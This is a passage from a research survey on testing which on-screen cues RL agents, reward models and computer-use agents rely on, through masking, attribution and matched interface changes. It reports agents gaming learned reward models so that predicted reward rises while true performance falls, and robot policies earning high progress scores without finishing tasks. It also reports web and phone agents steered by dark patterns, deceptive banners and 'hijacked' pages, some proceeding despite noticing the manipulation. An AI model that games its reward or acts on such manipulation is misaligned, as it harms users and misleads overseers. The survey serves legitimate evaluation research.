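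Agents could still exploit the learned rewards when the score was hidden. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found ways to raise the predicted reward while their true scores fell. Normally, annotators kept judging new clips and could correct such loopholes. Michaud and colleagues also stopped updating their reward models, which may be another reason their policies did so much worse on the learned reward.

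In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) feared that their reward model might learn to recognise how many digits the score had. Their method, T-REX, takes a dozen playthroughs of a game, ranked from worst to best, and trains a reward model to give better playthroughs higher totals. In most of the Atari games, the clip from the better playthrough started no earlier in play than the clip from the worse one, so it would usually show a higher score. A model could therefore do well by responding to the size of the score rather than to changes in it.

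The masks covered the score and the lives in every game. They also covered the sector number and remaining enemies in Beam Rider, the lower half of the dashboard in Enduro, the power level and inventory in Hero, and the oxygen bar and diver count in Seaquest. A good Seaquest player needs both the oxygen bar and the diver count. With the oxygen bar hidden, a reward model can't distinguish a full tank from an almost empty one in a single frame stack, so it can't give the agent credit for surfacing just in time.

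Brown and colleagues also made occlusion maps of the finished reward models by painting small squares in the background colour over each of the four images. In Enduro, the maps still highlighted the odometer, which the mask had left uncovered. Distance driven is a good guide to progress in the game, so the model may have relied on one counter in place of another. In Breakout, the maps highlighted the remaining bricks, which give much the same information as the hidden score. The bricks were evidently a good substitute, since agents trained on that model averaged 221 points in the best of three runs, while the best game in the training set scored 32.

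All three projects masked the score as a precaution, and none reports how its reward models would have performed with the score visible. Their results are good evidence that reward learning can work without the display, but they don't show how much the display would have distorted it.

### Reward models for robots

Recent visual reward models mostly judge videos of robots, which seldom include a score. A similar shortcut for them is to reward images that look like success. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reward, the most common failure was a policy that earned high predicted progress without completing the task. These models sometimes treated an object disappearing behind the robot as if the robot had lifted it. Relying on cues that were merely consistent with the goal was the main error in 18% to 21% of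 the failures analysed for these models, and in 15% for the paper's own specialised model. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never succeeded.

Errors like these also appear in ordinary recordings, before any agent could exploit them. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which a robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended up holding it above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data, gave the attempt the maximum score.

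*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes the nearest equivalent to removing the score, a test that shows a model the same attempt from two cameras, only one of which captures the outcome. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5's final progress estimate was 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the camera on the robot's wrist. Most of the models tested also withheld credit when they could not see the outcome, as they should if their estimates depend on it.

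In another example, however, the wrist camera showed the robot dropping a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's progress estimate still kept rising to 100%. The camera test shows that the model needs a view of the result before it raises its estimate. Changing which basket receives the product tests whether the result must also be correct.

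## Masking and attribution in Procgen games

An agent that uses the score to keep its place in a memorised routine can play a fixed Atari game perfectly, and the memorisation does not show in its return. It is easier to detect in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates each level from a random seed, because a cue that works only on one level is useless on the next. An experimenter can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on new ones. The drop in performance measures how much the agent relied on details of the training levels.

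### The gap between old and new levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, which later became one of the Procgen games. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to run and jump past saws, enemies and lava to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. The researchers trained agents for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels, using the same two kinds of network as the Sonic experiment. These are the percentages of levels the agents completed:

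| Training levels | NatureCNN, training levels | NatureCNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The gap between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels combines the effects of every level-specific cue, so it doesn't show which part of the screen the agent relied on. It also doesn't reveal cues that work on all the levels. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that runs right and ignores the coin would do equally well on training levels and new ones.

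Cobbe and colleagues also tried masking as a training method. They covered several randomly sized rectangles in each image with random colours, which improved performance on new levels for agents trained on 500 levels. This training makes masks familiar to the agent. But like retraining with a counter hidden, it produces a different agent, which may rely less on a counter than an agent trained without masks.

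### Velocity squares

A CoinRun agent needs to know its velocity to time its jumps. Cobbe and colleagues painted this information into two small squares in the top left corner of each image instead of relying on a frame stack or memory. The shade of the left square gives the horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right. The right square gives the vertical velocity, with black for down and white for up.

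These squares are an artificial gauge, and a good player without memory or a frame stack should use them. Cobbe and colleagues report that agents learned fastest with the squares, and that agents with frame stacks or memory instead gave similar results but did less well on new levels. The paper describes this comparison only in words. Each alternative replaced the squares with another source of the same information.

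No published experiment seems to remove only the squares and measure how much the agent's performance drops. Such an experiment would need a carefully chosen mask, because every shade of grey represents a possible velocity. The usual black rectangle would indicate full speed to the left and downwards, and mid-grey would presumably indicate standing still. Copying the squares from another moment of play, like the borrowed scores described earlier, would at least make the false reading vary.

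### Attribution inside the network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a CoinRun agent that received the squares and had no memory or frame stack. After about 2 billion training steps, it failed about one level in 200. Since the coin is the only reward, the agent's value estimate is roughly the probability of completing the level, discounted slightly for delay.

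Instead of masking pixels, they divided the value estimate among the units of a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers. Let A(x) be that layer's activations for image x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). Their method, integrated gradients, increases the activations from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect along the way:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

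The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0). The integral matters when a unit's effect levels off. Suppose a coin-detecting unit raises the value estimate by 0.1 as its activation goes from 0 to 1, and further activation has no effect. If its activation is 2, the ordinary gradient is zero, so the unit looks irrelevant. The average gradient along the path is 0.05, and multiplying this by 2 gives the correct contribution of 0.1.

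The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the layer's 32 channels into a few features, and labelled each feature by looking at the parts of images that activated it most. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. But the labels can be incomplete. The coin feature also responded strongly to the left velocity square when it was white, so the same channels seem to detect coins in one part of the image and speed in another.

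Attribution can also be ambiguous when two things always appear together. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the end of the level has both a coin and a long wall, and the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods would give the same estimates on every normal level but very different attributions.

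### Blinding the network or hiding the object

To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to make it blind to a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction in the space of channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of an activation lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. In practice this was close to switching off one channel. They also ran the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, which could still kill the player. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by what it hit:

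| Condition | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit buzzsaws more often and had no measurable effect on its other failures. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, but enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to detect some of these while they were moving left. Counting failures by cause makes this a much stronger test than measuring return alone, since return would also fall if an edit made the agent worse at the game in general.

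Blinding the network to buzzsaws raised the rate of buzzsaw failures by 12.39 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.83-point increase caused by hiding the buzzsaws on the screen. Further edits raised this share to about half at most without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Hiding an object on the screen removes every visual cue to it, so it measures how much the agent needs to see the object. Blinding a feature measures only how much of that information passes through one known part of the network. If an experimenter blinded a "score" feature and play didn't change, the agent might still be reading the score through other parts of the network.

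Each method also has side effects. Making a buzzsaw invisible leaves ordinary scenery, which should look familiar to the agent, but a black patch over a counter usually looks unfamiliar. Editing the network leaves the picture unchanged but may produce unfamiliar combinations of activations in later layers. It can also remove too much, as when erasing the coin feature might damage the agent's reading of its own speed.

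Sometimes one object in a game hides another. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues analysed, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the saw, moved too far right, and couldn't avoid it when it reappeared. This is a natural whole-episode occlusion test with no artificial fill, though a single case can't show how often such occlusions cause failures.

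### How the number of levels changes the features

Hilton and colleagues repeated the analysis on agents trained on different numbers of levels. They trained two agents for each number, and two researchers judged what share of the features made sense. A feature had to respond consistently to the same objects, and its effect on the value estimate had to be reasonable. These are averages of their results:

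| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

For an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly throughout a level and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the agent had memorised how many steps remained until the end. If so, the agent was using the scenery as a timer, and covering any one background object would probably have little effect.

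"Understanding RL Vision" proposes the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise when training is varied enough. The trend across agents trained on different numbers of levels fits the hypothesis, but the judgements of interpretability were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers also weren't fully blind to the number of training levels, since a smooth value curve revealed it.

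### Moving the coin

Training an agent on more levels can't teach it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level if the two always occur together. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

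An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that in *CoinRun*, an agent trained in the standard way collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a policy that chose at random among three rightward moves collected 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance over 50,000 levels, but the trained agent was also better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the visible coin somewhat more often, so it may have had a small effect on their play.

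Masking the coin on ordinary levels would have revealed very little about the agent's goal. The screen shows only the area around the player, so even an agent that seeks coins has to run right until one comes into view. If the coin were invisible, the agent would probably keep running and hit it at the end anyway. The table shows what we would expect from two invented agents:

| Agent | Coin at the end, hidden | Coin moved, visible | Coin moved, hidden |
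|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs right | Collects it | Collects it only by accident | Collects it only by accident |
| Runs right until it sees a coin, then heads for it | Usually collects it | Collects it | Collects it only by accident |

Hiding the coin is informative only after the experimenter has moved it. Even then, the test shows whether the agent uses the coin but does not show what the agent pursues instead.

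Masking could have revealed more about the value estimate. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall and sometimes the coin, so the maps alone couldn't rule out an effect of the coin.

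The agent's policy also differed from its value estimate. The researchers changed the end wall so that the player could run through it. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. This suggests that the policy was to move right, while the value estimate depended on being near the wall. Someone who studied only the value estimate would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

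The team also tested the published network from the blinding experiment on levels with a moved coin. It too ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though its value estimate had responded to coins on ordinary levels. This version of CoinRun doesn't paint the velocity squares, so the trial also happened to test the network without them. The network could evidently still cross levels, but the team gave no success rate, so we don't know how much the missing squares affected its performance. Langosco and colleagues' own agents learned to reach the end reliably without the squares, a frame stack or memory.

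Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. An experimenter could similarly discourage reliance on a counter by making it wrong in a few training games, if the agent doesn't need the counter.

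### Keys that are only a display

Langosco and colleagues also observed an agent that seemed to mistake an on-screen display for part of the game. In their game Keys and Chests, the player collects keys in a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens with a key. The keys the player holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

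The agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. Occasionally, an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

Moving the key display to another corner would test whether the agent mistakes the displayed keys for real ones. If it does, it should head for the new corner. Hiding the display would be a worse test because it would also hide whether the agent has a key to open a chest with.

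### Training with saliency maps

Some researchers have used saliency maps to train agents as well as to examine them. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, add a masking test to the training procedure. Their method, SGQN, makes a gradient map of the Q-value, keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and blacks out the rest. It then penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the full and masked pictures:

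L = E[ (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))² ]

The mask M is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the others. If the full picture gives a Q-value of 10 and the masked one gives 7, the penalty is the squared difference, 9. Training therefore pushes the network to base its estimate on the highlighted pixels. In a second training task, the network predicts the original picture's map from a version blended with an unrelated image.

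They tested SGQN on simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk or balancing a pole, not on Procgen. The agents trained with a plain background and then faced backgrounds taken from videos. The harder test also replaced the ground and shadows. These are average scores over five tasks, starting from a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC):

| Method | Training background | Easier videos | Harder videos |
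|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with the masking penalty | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with map prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 748 |

The combination helps agents cope with new scenery. But these tasks have no score or timer, and the method could make an agent rely more on a counter on screens that have one. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty depends on the early maps being reasonably good. In the custom version of Pong described earlier, the displayed scores received the largest share of relevance at the start of training. If an early SGQN map highlighted the score, the penalty would train the network to rely on the score and ignore much of the game.

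### Uneven saliency across stacked frames

*A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a further problem in maps for agents with a frame stack. When a pole moved across the screen, the maps often highlighted its two latest positions in all three frames. In the oldest frame, the pole hadn't reached those positions yet, so the highlighted pixels were background.

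The SimGRL paper faults networks that combine the frames in their first layer, because this encourages them to extract features from the same places in every frame. SimGRL instead processes each frame separately in the early layers and combines the results later. It also blends each training frame with a natural photograph that shifts from frame to frame, so that the agent learns to ignore moving scenery.

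To measure the problem, they compare the highlighted pixels with the pixels of the object that matters:

TID = N_both / √(N_object · N_highlighted)

N_both is the number of pixels in both sets, and a perfect match scores 1. If the object and the highlighted area each cover 100 pixels per frame, and the overlaps in the three frames are 20, 80 and 90 pixels, the separate scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole stack scores 0.63, which does not show how poor the oldest frame's map is, so the researchers also report the variance between frames.

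On the harder videos, SimGRL averaged about 750 over six tasks, compared with 649 for SGQN. The largest absolute gain, from 544 to 727, was in swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart. Each of SimGRL's two changes improved performance on its own.

These gains show that the design works, but they are weaker evidence that uneven saliency caused the earlier failures, because processing the frames separately may have helped for other reasons. Song, Choi and colleagues could test their explanation directly by covering the highlighted background in only the oldest frame and measuring whether the agent's actions change.

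If the score display stays in the same place in every frame, a map that repeats one frame's highlights across the stack would still mark it correctly. But the map could wrongly suggest that the agent uses the score in every frame when it uses only the score in the newest one. Blending in photographs might not discourage reliance on the score, because the digits could remain readable at half strength.

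## Interface changes and agents that operate computers

Covering a counter in every frame hides it from a game-playing agent that receives only images. Agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones often receive the same information in several forms, so masking the screenshot may remove only one copy.

### What the agent receives

Most of these agents are built on a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text, including the next action. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, describe one step of such an agent with a formula equivalent to

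(rₜ, aₜ) = M(I, O₁…Oₜ, r₁…rₜ₋₁, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

M is the model, I is the user's instruction, the O's are the observations so far, the r's are the model's written reasoning, and the a's are its actions. The model therefore receives its own earlier reasoning along with the screen.

An observation can be a screenshot, a text description or both. For web pages, the text often comes from the document object model (DOM), the browser's tree of page elements with their wording and attributes. Android apps have a similar tree in XML. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, a benchmark published in September 2026, list what seven agents receive:

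| Agent | Image | Text about the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | None |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | None |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot | DOM |
| WebVoyager | Screenshot with elements marked | Text of the elements |
| OpenManus | None | Messages and tool output |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot | Words and icons recognised on the screen |
| AppAgent | Screenshot with elements labelled | Elements from the XML tree |

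### How a covered countdown gets through

Suppose a booking page displays "Offer ends in 04:59", and a tester paints a black rectangle over these words in the screenshot. Claude Computer Use no longer receives the countdown in its current observation, but Browser-Use still receives it from the DOM. OpenManus gets no screenshot, so the rectangle changes nothing. For Mobile-Agent-E, the result depends on whether text recognition runs before or after the masking.

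Even if the tester also deletes the countdown from the text tree, the agent's history may still contain it. If the tester starts masking at step 4, the screenshots from the first three steps still show the countdown. The reasoning from step 2 may also contain a sentence such as "less than five minutes left, so I should book now", which stays in the model's input even if the tester edits every earlier observation. The tester can search this history because it is readable, unlike a game-playing agent's memory vector. The user's instruction can also contain the deadline.

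An agent may also recover hidden information through its own actions. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which a deceptive banner diverted an agent that was looking for a white dress. The agent opened the page's source code and searched it for "white dress". An agent could find a countdown the same way if the tester masked it on the screen but left it in the code.

The tester should therefore remove the countdown from the page itself before the agent's first observation, leave an empty box of the same size so that nothing else moves, and start the agent with a fresh history. The tester can then search the model's complete input for the removed text to check whether any copy remains.

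### Clean and noisy versions of the same task

RealGUINoise has 207 tasks, 172 on saved copies of websites and 35 in Android apps. Each task has a clean version and a version with some disruption, such as a cookie banner, tiny text, slow loading, a fake search bar or an incoming call. Wu and colleagues count 42 kinds of disruption, although their appendix lists 39 for the web and 7 for phones. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5, and Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried each suitable task three times in each version, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as completed if any of the three attempts succeeded.

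All seven agents completed fewer tasks with the disruptions. These are the results for four of them:

| Agent | Clean | Disrupted | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | 85.6% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | 31.3% | 17.9% | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 40.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% |
| AppAgent | 40.0% | 8.6% | 78.6% |

OpenManus had the smallest relative fall, 13.8%. The two phone agents were tested on only 35 tasks. One fell from 14 completed tasks to 9, and the other from 14 to 3.

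Wu and colleagues also measured safety, the share of runs in which no action or consequence counted as unsafe. When disruptions were added, it fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use. Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent both started at 100% and fell to 80.0% and 54.3% respectively. Clicking some of the disruptions takes the agent to a page reading "You are hijacked!", which counts as unsafe, so part of the fall comes from hazards that the clean versions didn't contain.

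To compare the agent's route through each version, they counted the steps that an editor would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to turn the clean run into the disrupted one, and divided by the number of steps in the clean run:

Action Difference Rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a clean run takes five steps. With a banner on the page, the agent closes the banner, repeats a click that failed, and does two of the original steps differently. Those two insertions and two substitutions give a rate of 4/5 = 0.8. The agents' averages ranged from 0.79 to 1.34. Even when both runs completed the task, the mean was 0.81, so a count of completed tasks doesn't show large differences in what the agents did.

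A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, since closing a banner is correct but still counts as a difference. Self-Operating Computer had the highest rate and also completed the largest number of disrupted tasks, probably because it kept correcting itself. AppAgent had the lowest rate and completed the fewest, and a run that fails early has less time to diverge.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.81 comes from the disruptions. These agents vary from run to run even on an unchanged page, and Wu and colleagues don't report the rate between two clean runs of the same task. If that rate were 0.6, ordinary variation would account for most of the 0.81.

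### Robustness and reliance

A robustness benchmark measures how much worse an agent does when the interface changes in ways that shouldn't prevent a competent user from finishing the task. A reliance test starts from a claim about one element, such as "this agent hurries when a countdown is short". The tester predicts how the agent's behaviour should change when that element is removed or altered, then changes only that element, and makes an equally large change elsewhere as a control.

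RealGUINoise is a robustness benchmark, and a fall in success on it doesn't show which cue an agent was using. OpenManus receives no screenshots, yet its success fell by 6.2% under "visual" disruptions. This may be chance, or the disruptions may have reached it as text rather than images, since the researchers made them by editing the pages' code.

Results for single kinds of disruption come closer to isolating a cause, but each kind has only about five tasks. Incoming calls reduced success by 100% on a handful of phone tasks. The web disruption most like a gauge is a fake progress bar, but Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for it. Showing a false progress bar, like showing a wrong score in a game, is also a different test from hiding a real one.

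GUI-Robust, an earlier dataset by Yang and colleagues, covers seven kinds of anomaly, including pop-ups and error messages. It contains 5,318 tasks, according to Wang and colleagues. Its examples are static, so it has the same limitation as a single-frame test.

### Zoom

Wang and colleagues also used single screenshots. They tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, by giving them a screenshot and an instruction and asking where to click. The 390 test cases came from real websites, and they displayed each page normally and at 70% zoom.

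Zooming out reduced accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording of the instruction. More individual outcomes changed than these net figures show. For GTA1, the model with the largest drop, the outcome changed in 21.5% of cases when the instruction described the target by its position. Given the net loss of 7.9 points, about 14.7% of cases went from right to wrong and 6.8% from wrong to right.

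The researchers conclude that the models encode absolute positions at a fixed scale. But zooming out also makes the text smaller, which could have caused the errors. In another of their tests, shrinking only the text had no significant effect on any of the models, which makes text size a less likely explanation. The test doesn't rule out text size, because it never shrank the text below 80% of its original size or below 11 pixels. An experimenter could test for reliance on position by moving the target while keeping everything at its normal size, then checking whether the model clicks on the old location.

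The wording of the instruction affected accuracy far more than zoom did. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction described a button (for example, as the button above "Email") instead of naming it. Experimenters who alter the screen therefore have to keep the instruction exactly the same.

### Personalised screens

Two people who open the same app see different posts, songs and messages. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, October 2026) filled ten phone apps with content for ten user profiles while keeping each app's structure fixed, then gave six agents 120 tasks per profile. The agents received screenshots, the instruction and their own past actions, but no text tree.

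On average, the agents completed 50.0% of the tasks, with averages for individual users ranging from 43.8% to 53.1%. In the tasks where the instruction and target were identical for everyone, the best and worst users differed by 6.9 points. This is weak evidence that the content mattered, because each user's average covers 360 runs, and if every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the highest and lowest of ten such averages would typically differ by about 8 points.

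Park and colleagues also divided the tasks into subgoals, and agents' success rate on these was 12.1 points lower on screens with personalised content than on screens that were the same for everyone. Agents often chose a wrong item from the user's list, sometimes one with a similar title. The comparison doesn't match the screens for difficulty, since a shared screen may only require pressing a navigation button, while a personalised one may require finding a particular post among twenty. Keeping the target in place and changing only the items around it would separate the effect of the content from the difficulty of searching a list.

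### Removing a single element

Some of the work closest to a reliance test concerns dark patterns, interface designs that steer people towards choices they didn't intend. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 web tasks, each with one dark pattern, and a control version of each page with the deceptive elements removed. They ran every agent ten times on each task.

Eighty of these tasks used urgency, a category that includes countdown timers, limited-availability messages and time-limited offers. The urgency elements steered agents to the designer's preferred outcome in 50.0% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, 76.8% for GPT-5 and 87.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 22.7% for people. On the control pages, no agent reached an unwanted outcome, and each completed at least 98.7% of the tasks.

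The controls are good evidence that the deceptive elements caused the behaviour, but the evidence is weaker for patterns where removing the element also makes the unwanted outcome impossible. For example, if a flower shop adds a vase to every order, an agent can't buy the vase by accident once the page stops adding it. The urgency figures combine timers with other messages, so they don't measure the effect of a timer alone. Even on a page with a timer, removing the element takes away the number, the wording and the coloured box, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

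*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) includes an experiment that alters a dark pattern instead of removing it. The researchers changed the interface attributes of a premium-subscription offer and recorded how web agents responded to each version. Such tests can show which features of an element affect an agent's response.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern, including a countdown timer on a product page. It recorded separately whether an agent's reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether the agent avoided it. Agents often failed to notice the manipulation, and some that did notice went ahead with the task anyway. An agent's comment about a countdown is therefore poor evidence of how the countdown affects its actions.

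None of these results isolates the effect of a timer or a displayed score.

### A matched test on a booking form

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel rate with free cancellation, and the terms for each rate are behind a link. The page shows a countdown, but the user has told the agent that the hotel guarantees its prices until tomorrow, so the agent has no reason to hurry. The tester suspects that the countdown makes the agent book without opening the terms.

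The tester prepares 100 forms with different hotels and prices, and runs each form in six versions, always with a fresh history. The countdown falls by ten seconds per action, however long the model takes to respond, and nothing happens when it reaches zero. These are invented results:

| Version | Screenshot | DOM | Forms where the agent opened the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 04:59 | 04:59 | 40 |
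| Covered in the screenshot | Blank box | 04:59 | 42 |
| Deleted from the DOM text | 04:59 | Nothing | 43 |
| Removed from both | Blank box | Nothing | 78 |
| Replaced by another notice | "Free Wi-Fi" | "Free Wi-Fi" | 76 |
| Long countdown | 23:59:59 | 23:59:59 | 75 |

This agent hurries if it can read either copy of the countdown, so masking changes its behaviour only when both copies are removed. A tester who covered the countdown only in the screenshot would conclude that it has almost no effect. The Wi-Fi notice has the same size and colours as the countdown but does little harm, which rules out distraction by a coloured box as the cause. The long countdown also does little harm, so the agent is responding to how little time is left rather than to the presence of a clock.

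The tester should run one version twice to measure how much the results vary by chance. If the agent opens the terms on 78 forms the first time and 76 the second, the difference of 38 forms between the ordinary page and the page without a countdown is far too large to be chance.

Counting correct bookings could miss all of this. If the cheapest rate happened to allow cancellation on 95 of the 100 forms, an agent that never opened the terms could still book correctly on those 95. The price guarantee also matters, because hurrying might be sensible without it. The same results would then show that the agent relies on the countdown, but not that doing so is a mistake.
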